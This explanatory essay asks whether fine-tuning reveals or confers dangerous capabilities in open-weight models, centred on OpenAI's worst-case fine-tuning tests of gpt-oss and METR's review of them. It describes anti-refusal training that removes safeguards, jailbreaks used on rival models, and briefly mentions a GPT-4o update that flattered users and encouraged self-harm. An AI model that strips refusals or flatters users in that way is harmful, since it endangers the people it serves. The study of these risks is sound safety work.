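# Does It Matter for Open-Weight Risk Whether Fine-Tuning Reveals or Confers a Capability?

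## The distinction and the argument that it makes no difference to risk

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Together with the architecture (the structure of the calculation), they determine what the model computes. A company that keeps its weights private can offer the model through an online service, where it can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a version that turns out badly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In 2025 OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads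 a month, because nobody can recall the copies. Open-weight models also trail the most capable private ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of data or tasks. Developers use it to turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant, and they usually include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Anti-refusal training is fine-tuning that stops a model from declining such requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. With enough data and fine-tuning, a user can undo any safeguard, so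 developers can at best make this laborious. A safeguard's tamper resistance is the amount of further training it can survive.

An attacker can also train the model on the dangerous subject itself. Evaluators do the same to estimate the worst case, fine-tuning a model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous domain. This is called malicious fine-tuning, and OpenAI did it with gpt-oss before releasing the model. The *Singapore Consensus* treats this kind of analysis as a requirement for any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model, but acknowledges that it is still unclear how to make the estimate rigorous.

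### Revealing and conferring

Fine-tuning can make a model better at a dangerous task by revealing a capability or by conferring one. It reveals a capability if the model already had it but did not show it, and confers one if the model lacked it and learned it from the new data.

If a model saw a lot of French in pretraining but its developer then trained it to reply only in English, fine-tuning it on a few dozen French replies may be enough to make it write fluent French. That fluency came from pretraining. By contrast, when a manufacturer fine-tunes a model on its private catalogue of parts, the model learns to match part numbers to parts. No prompt could have made the original model do this, because the numbers never appeared in its training data.

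The French was a latent capability, an ability that a model has but does not show under ordinary use. Elicitation is any effort to get a model's best performance on a task, by prompts, tools or fine-tuning, and elicitation cost is the data, computing, money and skill needed to bring the model to a given level. (Researchers also write of "eliciting" versus "teaching", or "elicitation" versus "creation", for roughly the contrast between revealing and conferring.)

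Real training runs often both reveal and confer knowledge. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a language model through fine-tuning on the identifier codes of the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical signs and symptoms. Pretraining had left the model with latent knowledge of some codes but not others. Early in training, it learned the latent codes at a rate of 21.1% per epoch (one pass through the data), against 9.7% for the rest. It had finished learning the latent codes by epoch 10 but was still acquiring the others through epoch 20, a difference that a single accuracy score at the end would not show.

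A score at the beginning doesn't help much either. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and an absent one can produce identical results before any fine-tuning. They propose to measure how much information the fine-tuning data has to supply. Before the model trains on each example, one records its loss on that example, which is the number of bits it would take to encode the right answer given the model's current predictions. One then adds up the losses over n examples and subtracts what the finished model would need for n fresh examples:

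EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here θᵢ₋₁ denotes the weights just before example i, ℓ the loss on that example, θ* the final weights, and L_test the average loss on fresh data. Suppose a model trains on 100 examples, with a loss of 5 bits on each of the first 10 and 1 bit on each of the rest, and its final average loss on fresh examples is 1 bit. The excess is 50 + 90 − 100 = 40 bits. If the loss dropped only after 80 examples, the excess would be 400 + 20 − 100 = 320 bits. A low excess relative to the improvement suggests that fine-tuning revealed the capability, and a high one suggests that fine-tuning conferred it. A single example can sometimes produce most of the improvement when the model lacks only an indication of which existing skill to apply.

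The accompanying experiments used small language models and tasks such as arithmetic. When the researchers first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, a later task that would otherwise have needed teaching behaved like elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the tasks were benign and the models small, this factor may not carry over to fields such as virology. The measure also depends on the training algorithm, which makes different set-ups harder to compare.

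Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line by reach. A language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability, so in a strict sense it can produce nearly everything. What interests them is what it can produce in practice, within a finite budget for sampling, search and training. Training that makes behaviours inside this range more frequent is elicitation, and training that extends the range is creation. They show that much fine-tuning with rewards, at its optimum, only reweights the probabilities that were there before:

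q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

In this formula, p₀ is the original model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, q is the probability after training, R is the reward, and β sets how tightly training holds the model to its starting point. If a prompt has only two possible responses, the good one earns 1 more unit of reward than the bad one, and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the good response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that originally gave the good response once in 1,000 tries would then give it about 96% of the time, while one that gave it once in a billion tries would still give it only about once in 45,000.

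The jump from 0.1% to 96% would look like a new ability on a benchmark. By this criterion, the original model already had the ability, since anyone prepared to sample a few thousand answers could have got it from that model. Li and Liu conclude that a gain in performance does not by itself show that training created anything. Their distinction also depends partly on the sampling budget, even before attackers are considered. A behaviour that turns up once in a million attempts may be latent for a large laboratory and, for practical purposes, absent for a hobbyist.

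### What a model can do, and what a person can do with it

Philosophers have offered a more general account, the conditional analysis of model abilities. It adapts an old idea about people, that someone can do a thing if they would do it if they tried. On this account, a model can do a task if there are some background conditions (a way of prompting, a way of sampling its answers) under which, reliably over many instances of the task, its output succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that it aims at the task.

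One can test from outside whether a model "aims at" a task, and the term need not imply a mind. The output should change when the task changes, but not when only the wording does. Suppose a prompt tells a model to reply 57 to any question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's answer of 57 is correct only by coincidence and isn't evidence that it can add, because it would still answer 57 if 23 were changed to 24.

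On this account, refusal training makes a model much less likely to attempt a harmful task, but for most abilities, its chance of success when it does try stays about the same. Anti-refusal training is therefore the clearest case of fine-tuning that reveals a capability.

Applying the analysis requires saying what counts as the same model. Its proponents adopt the convention that a model is its parameters and architecture, and they treat prompts, sampling methods and content filters as background conditions. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so on this convention it produces a second model. Saying that fine-tuning revealed an ability then means that the original model already satisfied the conditional, while saying that it conferred the ability means that only the new model does. The proponents allow that fine-tuning gives indirect evidence about the original model when it succeeds with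 very little computing compared with the original training, since the ability was then probably there already. They suggest that the amount of computing could roughly measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

They separate all this from the question of what a user can do with a model. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that cannot create it on its own.

People who assess the risk of a release need to know what users could do with the model, because a downloaded model does harm only when someone uses it, and anyone who holds the weights can modify them. What users can do may differ from what the model can do. If a private service has a perfect content filter, the model keeps its ability but the public cannot use it. Once the weights are public, a user can run the model without the filter. The relevant measure for users is extractable capability, the highest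 level of capability that a stated kind of actor could reach with the weights at a stated cost. It might also serve as a rule for release.

### The argument

With the question put that way, there is a short argument that the distinction between revealing and conferring is idle.

1. The harm that a release makes possible depends on what attackers can do with the weights and on what it costs them.
2. Releasing the weights lets attackers fine-tune the model, and the developer can neither stop them nor take the weights back.
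3. Attackers who reach the same level of ability at the same cost can do the same harm with it, whether their fine-tuning revealed the ability or conferred it.
4. So if revealing and conferring both fall within the attackers' budget, the label changes nothing about the risk.

The conclusion follows, but it is conditional, and a lot depends on what "cost" includes. Besides computing, conferring an ability requires somebody to supply the content. An attacker who wants to teach a model an expert skill must find the right material, recognise it as right and prepare it for training, and an attacker who can do all that may have less need of the model. Counting only the computing bill can therefore make revealing and conferring look equally costly when they are not.

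The first premise also needs a baseline. A decision to release a model should depend on marginal risk, the risk that the release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. If any of a dozen older open models would reach the same level after the same training on the same data, the attacker is dangerous, but the new release has hardly changed that. This limits what the argument can establish about a particular model. It still doesn't matter whether fine-tuning reveals or confers the capability, because the comparison with older models is also about ability and cost.

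A better defense of the distinction is that it helps predict how much data and computing an actor would need. In discussing safety, Donoway and colleagues argue that actors with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with minimal data and computing, whereas an ability that someone must teach the model presents a higher and more predictable barrier. I think someone who believes the distinction makes no difference to risk can accept this. The label is then evidence about the resources required, and it stops being useful once somebody has measured them.

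### Who comes close to holding it

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, come close to making this argument. They define "fine-tuning a model to achieve X" as fine-tuning it to obtain a capability X, or some threshold level of X. The definition does not depend on whether the model already had X. In an appendix they group the two cases together, describing users as "amplifying or appending specific capabilities".

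Their argument concerns small groups outside any government that already want to carry out a chemical attack. Cheaper fine-tuning lowers what an attack costs such a group but doesn't change what the group hopes to gain, which depends on its motives. Some groups that didn't consider an attack worth the trouble will now decide that it is, so we should expect more attempts overall, even if most groups still do nothing. The price of fine-tuning was already falling. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model, cut the number of parameters to train on GPT-3 by a factor of about 10,000. Combining it with lower numerical precision cut the memory needed 15-fold.

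Chan and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that progress in algorithms will soon let attackers train a model from scratch, so downloadable weights add little. They reply that if a model cost $100 million to train and the price halved every nine months, it would take about 12 years to reach $1,000, and society could use that time to prepare. The second objection is that cheap fine-tuning helps defenders. They doubt that it helps states much against these groups, because states mostly struggle to trace attacks, since they lack sensors in the right places, and to punish them, since they lack jurisdiction. They leave open the wider balance between attack and defence, and they did not think the models of 2023 were yet much help with their example.

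They do, however, use the distinction to estimate attackers' costs. Removing safeguards, they write, seems extremely cheap and needs no data that is hard to find. Adding a capability that a developer has kept out is much less certain, because the data may be scarce and some of the know-how may never have reached the internet. They give the distinction no other weight, which is roughly what the argument implies they should do.

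*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) also groups revealing a capability with conferring one. It argues that outside auditors should be able to fine-tune the models they examine, and gives two reasons under a single heading: fine-tuning can uncover dormant harmful abilities, and it can show what later modification might do. The same experiment serves both purposes for an auditor who wants to know what could go wrong after release.

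Advocates of fine-tuning evaluations have made this argument more bluntly on AI safety forums. One doubter asked whether any evaluation would still be informative if evaluators could fine-tune the model, since training on a billion tokens of virology papers would presumably raise its score on a virology test regardless of what it knew before. The reply was that it depends on what the evaluation is for. If a company offers a model only through a closed service, with no fine-tuning, evaluators can leave fine-tuning out. If the company plans to publish the weights, or fears their theft, evaluators should train the model on the task attackers care about, because attackers will do the same. This seems right about published weights, but the doubter's concern still matters, because if nearly every model would pass after that much training, we learn little about a particular model when it passes.

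### An invented example

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 would-be attackers, 600 can spend less than $100, 300 can spend between $100 and $10,000, and 100 can spend more than that. If obtaining a capability through fine-tuning costs $100, 400 of them can afford it. If it costs $10,000, 100 can. Both numbers are the same whether fine-tuning reveals the capability or confers it.

Suppose an older open model already offers the same ability for $10,000 and a new release offers it for $100. The release then adds 300 attackers. If the older model had also offered it for $100, the release would add none.

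Whether an ability is latent or absent does affect the estimated number of attackers while the cost is unknown. Suppose an evaluator thinks a latent ability has a 90% chance of costing $100 and a 10% chance of costing $10,000, while an absent one has a 20% chance of costing $100 and an 80% chance of costing $10,000. With 400 attackers at the lower cost and 100 at the higher, the expected number is 370 if the ability is latent (0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 100) and 160 if it is absent. If a test then shows that the true cost is $100, the number is 400 in both cases.

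In practice, we don't know attackers' budgets, and lack of skill may limit them more than lack of money. The example also assumes that everyone who can afford the ability is equally likely to use it. Better figures for cost and motive would change the totals, but the totals still wouldn't depend on whether we say fine-tuning reveals the ability or confers it.

### What the distinction might still be good for

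Someone can accept all of this and still think that the difference matters for purposes other than counting attackers, such as assigning responsibility. If a dangerous ability was already in the weights, the developer put it there and gave it away, whereas much of the blame seems to belong to a stranger who taught it to the model later. Rules based on the size of a modification may not match this division of blame, since, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes, removing a model's safeguards takes negligible computing and falls below any threshold for a significant modification.

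The distinction may also matter for comparing models. If evaluators fine-tune one model for a task and test another without fine-tuning it, the gap between the scores could reflect the fine-tuning as much as any difference in the original weights.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards or withholds release. Someone has to decide whether the threshold applies to the model as released or to what others could make of it, and how much safety margin to leave below it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that open-weight models need a different margin because most deployment safeguards are unavailable after release.

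A researcher who trains a model on hazardous material and then reports that the model had a hidden ability may be overclaiming. The report is a claim about the original weights, but the experiment may show only that the tuned model can do the task. That is enough reason to worry about an attacker with the same data and budget, but it does not establish that the ability was latent.

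## OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss before release

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the company's account of how it used them.

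Developers of earlier open models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this covers only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. They therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss themselves, as such an attacker would. They kept the resulting models private and published only an outline of the method.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

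The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, the means to collect data on a dangerous subject, and a strong set-up for reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results). They also assumed that the attacker could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, enough for a lot of further training, but lacked the expertise and computing to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

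The attacker's budget is large compared with the cost of training the model itself. OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. If the attacker can't build such a model, it is probably mainly because they lack expertise, data, and the money for failed runs before a successful one.

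OpenAI also used its own most effective training methods to simulate an attacker, and few real attackers could match them. This makes it a stricter test, at least of what attackers within the assumed budget could do.

Wallace and colleagues considered two kinds of training such an attacker might use. Anti-refusal training teaches the model not to refuse harmful requests, and domain-specific capability training aims to improve its skills in a dangerous field. They point out that somebody might do the latter without meaning any harm, since training a model to be better at general science or computer security may also make it better at harmful tasks in those fields.

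These categories correspond only roughly to revealing and conferring a capability, because training in a dangerous field can do both. But the researchers tested the anti-refusal version separately from the versions with full biology or cyber training, so they could at least see how much of a gain came from ending refusals.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI wanted to know how capable it was compared with existing models and whether it advanced the frontier in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also wanted to know how much stronger elicitation could raise the model's scores, and how easily someone could do this after release. To decide whether to release the model, OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune it to reach "High" capability under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.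 In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

### Biology

Anti-refusal training cut refusals of unsafe requests to near 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. For the full biology version, the researchers also trained the model to search the web better and to answer biology questions, using some data from experts.

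Gryphon Free Response, a test that OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, shows that a released model's score can be misleading. The test requires long written answers about creating biological threats. The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, and a model with no relevant knowledge would have scored the same. After fine-tuning, gpt-oss scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

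Fine-tuning may not have been necessary to score above zero. Rival models also refused these questions, so the researchers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a safeguard) and repeated sampling on them. They don't report trying either method on the released gpt-oss, so it's unclear how much of the gain was possible without fine-tuning.

The other three main tests are less overtly dangerous, and the released model rarely refused them. The results after full biology training looked like this:

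| Test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about biological threats | about 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that specialists rarely write down | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
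| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3 |

The main comparison was OpenAI's o3, a private reasoning model that the company had already judged to be below High. The one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge doesn't mean much, because OpenAI ranks o3 first on that test too. Wallace and colleagues also warn that their numbers are not exactly comparable with the model card's, because they used a near-final version of gpt-oss.

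SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing. SecureBio still judged it less reliable than o3, with less thorough answers. Asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer didn't help.

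The fine-tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed other open models, but at least one of them came close on most tests, even though none had been fine-tuned in the same way. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string of text. They trained gpt-oss on 264 of these and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. Its score on that test rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. According to OpenAI, the gap was only 3 percentage points.

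OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, small simulated networks in which a model has to chain together several steps of an attack. Every model scored 0% without hints, but the published accounts disagree on whether hints helped. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% unless they had hints, whereas OpenAI says that no model solved any range even with hints.

In case reinforcement learning was the wrong method, the researchers also trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from a stronger internal model and had it choose among several possible next steps. None of this added more than four percentage points.

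An attacker can also just try again. To estimate how far this would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the percentage of challenges the model solves within k attempts:

pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the inferred chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how similar the attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, while a lower α means the model tends to repeat its mistakes. If p is 10%, a 75% chance of at least one success takes 14 attempts when they are independent and about 173 when α is 0.5.

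OpenAI estimated from the actual scores that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. A well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws on private machines might be able to afford that many. Someone attacking a live system probably couldn't make that many, because hundreds of failures would attract attention. Li and Liu's point about sampling budgets applies here, though the risk of detection, as well as money, may limit an attacker.

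### What the release decision used

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity even after robust fine-tuning. The group judged what the model could do after everything the researchers had done to it, so it did not need to know how much of that ability the original weights already contained.

Suppose the model had answered the Gryphon questions from the start but had lacked the knowledge to score any points, and fine-tuning had then added enough knowledge to reach the same final score. Fine-tuning would have conferred the capability instead of revealing it, but the comparisons with High and with other open models would have been the same. This favours the view that the distinction doesn't matter for open-weight risk.

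OpenAI also seems to have meant to count both the abilities fine-tuning reveals and those it confers, since its stated position makes no exception for abilities the attacker adds. It says that users can modify open models to "expand their initial capabilities", that malicious parties can do so too, and that a rigorous assessment should test the modifications those parties could feasibly make.

However, the outcome is weaker evidence than this policy. The total came out below High, so the part already in the weights must have been below High too, and someone who held developers responsible only for revealed capabilities would also have approved the release. A model that reached High only because fine-tuning had taught it something new would have been a harder case, but OpenAI did not face that case with gpt-oss. It is hard to say exactly how the company would have decided, since it describes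 its judgment as holistic and has not published its criteria for High.

In the 2025 paper, the researchers wrote that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. In the later version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they wrote that the results led them to believe that the net new harm from release "is limited". Both versions concern what attackers gain, regardless of where it comes from. In the 2025 paper, the researchers also warned against looking only at marginal risk, because a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

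### Why the researchers sorted the gains anyway

Wallace and colleagues needed the distinction between revealing and conferring a capability, or something close to it, to explain why their training worked in biology but hardly at all in cybersecurity. They attribute most of the biology gain to anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. Neither helped much in cybersecurity. Anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove, because the original model never refused the cyber tests. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

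The model's main limitation in cybersecurity was a lack of general skill at carrying out long tasks. It wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, gave up on promising approaches too early and sometimes guessed. gpt-oss had extensive training in this kind of work before release, so the researchers were not surprised that training on a few hundred security challenges added little.

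The biology gain is harder to classify than their explanation suggests. Of the four main tests, only Gryphon Free Response drew many refusals, so the share of the gain we credit to anti-refusal training depends on which tests we average. Suppose a model scores 40 on three tests and 0 on a fourth because it refuses to answer. Anti-refusal training raises the fourth score to 40, and further training adds 4 points to each of the other three. Ending refusals then accounts for 40 of the 52 points gained across all four tests, or 77%, but for none of the 12 points gained if we leave out the fourth.

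Browsing is hard to classify as either a revealed or a conferred capability. The released gpt-oss could already use a browser, and the researchers trained it to use one better. Some of the resulting gain may be a latent skill that training brought out, and some may be a new one. But part of the information in the answers comes from the web and wasn't in the weights before or after training. This matters a lot for claims about what gpt-oss's weights contained, but hardly at all for risk, because attackers have the web too.

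Sorting the gains mainly helped predict what more effort would achieve. With refusals already near 0%, more anti-refusal training can't add much. More practice on security challenges looks unpromising as long as the model keeps failing for general reasons. A better tool environment might help, and the researchers list their tool environment among the study's limitations. They also acknowledge that their training data contained no examples of real, previously unknown vulnerabilities.

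The forecast is less clear in biology. Early versions lagged furthest behind experts on ProtocolQA, so the researchers built training data for that skill, but the model still fell short. More or better data might have closed the gap. OpenAI had also removed some hazardous biology from the pretraining data, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that restoring it could produce gains their method missed.

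OpenAI also relied on a judgment about latent ability when deciding which tests to run. Its framework covers a third kind of risk, AI that speeds up AI research, including improvements to itself. The researchers did no special fine-tuning for this risk. They reasoned that gpt-oss probably had only a "small elicitation gap", meaning that further training would reveal little, because its main training had already included many software and research tasks. They also thought the model was far below High and that modest fine-tuning was unlikely to add much. OpenAI tested the released and anti-refusal versions on this risk, and both fell well short of High.

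This is probably the strongest use of the distinction in this case. It spared OpenAI an expensive experiment, but if the judgment was wrong, OpenAI never measured the worst case for that risk. The distinction may still not matter in itself, since the label only helped to predict what further training would achieve.

The distinction also affects how many people could repeat the results. As Chan and colleagues expected, adding a capability demanded more than removing safeguards. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. A less skilled attacker might therefore get the gains that come from ending refusals but miss much of the rest. The researchers had asked how easily someone could apply stronger elicitation after release, but they did not measure the cost of elicitation for each level of ability, and OpenAI left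 cost estimates for later.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, measured how much more dangerous capability models show after their safeguards are removed. It tested Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on biochemical and cyber tasks, and found that the difference grew with model size. If this holds for newer models, the scores of released versions will increasingly understate what attackers can get from the weights.

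### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR (2025) later reported that it had read an early draft with preliminary results for a different model, o4-mini, as well as test transcripts and a description of the training data. OpenAI then ran the gpt-oss experiments in light of the reviewers' advice.

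METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as highly urgent. Seven were about stronger elicitation and six about additional tests. OpenAI says it adopted 9 of the 17, while METR's table adds up to 8. METR considers five of the six urgent ones implemented and the other, a request for clear criteria for High, only partly addressed. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all three reviewers and says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers called urgent.

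Some of the advice changed the results. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overstated how well models did, then reran every model. METR cared about this test because it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. A model that also passed ProtocolQA would have been much harder to classify as below High.

One of METR's urgent recommendations was that OpenAI report refusal rates before and after fine-tuning and specify which failures came from refusal and which from lack of ability. Two models could each score 30% on a 100-question test for different reasons. Suppose one answers every question and gets 70 wrong, while the other refuses 50 and gets 30 of the rest right. If the refused questions are no harder than the others, the second model would score 60% once it stopped refusing, while the first would stay at 30%.

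So someone who cares only about the total still has a reason to make this separation. If the fine-tuned model still refuses some questions, its score is not the worst case, and the evaluators have to train it further. OpenAI responded by publishing separate results for the anti-refusal version, and reports that the model never refused on ProtocolQA. METR counted the request as met. The model's failures on ProtocolQA therefore reflect a lack of ability, at least with the training and tools it had.

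A model can have a latent capability and still fail a task without refusing it. It may know the answer but fail to use it, for example because it searches badly or stops too soon. METR's request therefore rules out only one explanation for a low score.

METR's review did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI approved METR's account of the review before publication and had METR remove one reference to a confidential draft.

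OpenAI's threat model also did not cover actors with more resources than its hypothetical attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. An attacker could download that model and get, for almost no money, an ability that cost the start-up a large sum to develop. OpenAI's researchers had already noted that harmless training can raise dangerous capabilities as a by-product.

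A worst-case estimate is likely to be more reliable for abilities that fine-tuning reveals than for those it confers, because conferred abilities depend much more on who does the training. A richer actor would gain little from removing refusals that OpenAI had already removed, but could use more money, experts and data to teach the model a good deal that OpenAI's researchers did not.

### Cyber capabilities since 2025

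The gpt-oss scores show what one team could get from one model in the summer of 2025. Closed models improved quickly after that. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. We would expect roughly this if the main obstacle had been a lack of general skill, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was built for long coding tasks. But OpenAI did not isolate the cause, so security training may also have contributed.

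Practice data has also become easier to produce because researchers can now automatically turn published security challenges into environments where a model can train. This addresses one of the shortages that limited OpenAI's experiment.

By 2026 people were using open-weight models in real security work. In July of that year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform where many people download open models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Cisco has released open-weight models called Antares that search code for vulnerabilities. Attackers can use such models to find the same flaws that defenders do.

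Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web considers this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. We can't tell from either argument how much worse open models have made attacks. But gpt-oss's failure on the cyber ranges in 2025 is no longer a reason to think that open models in general are of little use to attackers.

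## Comparing open models when only one has been fine-tuned

OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because other open-weight models already came close to it in biology. But the comparison is uneven because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss and tested its three main rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, without fine-tuning them.

### The scores and why OpenAI trusted them

Because nobody can take back released weights, Wallace and colleagues put more emphasis on comparing gpt-oss with existing models than OpenAI had in earlier releases. On Gryphon Free Response, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was within noise of all three rival open models. It was about level with Kimi K2 on Biorisk Tacit Knowledge and slightly ahead of R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. Its clearest lead was on TroubleshootingBench, where it beat the rivals by a statistically significant margin. The original gpt-oss did too, so fine-tuning doesn't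 explain that lead. The researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3 in cybersecurity, so the evidence about open rivals is all from biology.

Besides being fine-tuned, gpt-oss could browse the web on the Gryphon questions while the rival models could not, according to OpenAI. To estimate what browsing might add to an open model, the researchers tested Perplexity Deep Research, an online service apparently built on DeepSeek R1.

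Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they are "underestimating" the rivals' "true worst-case capabilities", because they say they did not have the capacity to fine-tune every model. They still trust the conclusion because they expect most of the differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss. A rival that scores higher despite these differences is probably more capable.

This reasoning is sound within limits, because an attacker who fine-tunes a rival model can still use the original if the result is worse. Suppose gpt-oss scores 62 after fine-tuning and an untouched rival scores 60. Fine-tuning the rival could only narrow or reverse the gap, so the true lead is at most 2 points.

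That limit holds only if 62 is close to the best score anyone could get from gpt-oss. If better training would have raised gpt-oss to 68 while the rival stayed at 60, the true lead would be 8 points. The researchers list reasons they may have fallen short, including small training sets and simple tools. They therefore have good evidence against a large jump in what open models can do in biology, but weaker evidence for the exact size of the gap.

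They also made one fairer comparison, between the released gpt-oss without browsing and other open models. On most tests, at least one of those models already scored at or near the same level as gpt-oss. But this comparison only describes the models before an attacker has done any work on them.

The open models available for comparison also changed while OpenAI was testing. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio finished its analysis before Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out. OpenAI then found both new models competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The lead of 3 to 5 points that SecureBio had measured for gpt-oss was therefore over a model that was no longer the strongest alternative. The new models lowered the estimate of what gpt-oss would add, although gpt-oss was no less dangerous than before.

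### Marginal risk and a model's contribution

Marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do, is hard to estimate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a model's effect after release depends heavily on context.

The estimate also depends on the baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several baselines a company might use: human performance, the state of the world in some earlier year, its own previous model, or a competitor's model. They think marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute (total) risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence on how likely they are.

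Evaluators should express the increase as an absolute amount rather than a percentage. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

For an open-weight model and a particular dangerous ability, one can define the model's contribution as the number of attackers it enables minus the number that the best existing alternative already enables:

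contribution = N(c_new) − N(c_alt)

Here N(c) is the number of would-be attackers who can afford cost c, c_new is the cost of bringing the new model to the dangerous level, and c_alt is the lowest cost of reaching that level with anything that already exists. If the alternative costs the same or less, the new model's contribution is zero, because the alternative is still available.

In the earlier example, 400 of the 1,000 would-be attackers could afford $100 and 100 could afford $10,000. If the best alternative costs $10,000, a new model at $100 adds 300 would-be attackers who could afford the capability.

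The formula requires the alternative's elicitation cost, which OpenAI did not measure for the rivals. Suppose evaluators fine-tune the new model for $100, test the old one only as released, and conclude from its low score that nobody can use it. They will report a contribution of 400. The real figure could be 300 or zero, depending on how much fine-tuning the old model would have cost.

Putting a model's contribution at zero also means assuming a lot about attackers. Williams and colleagues consider the related question of whether a company can weaken its safeguards to match a competitor's without increasing the total risk of misuse. They give three conditions: attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They doubt the first two and think the third is unlikely to hold.

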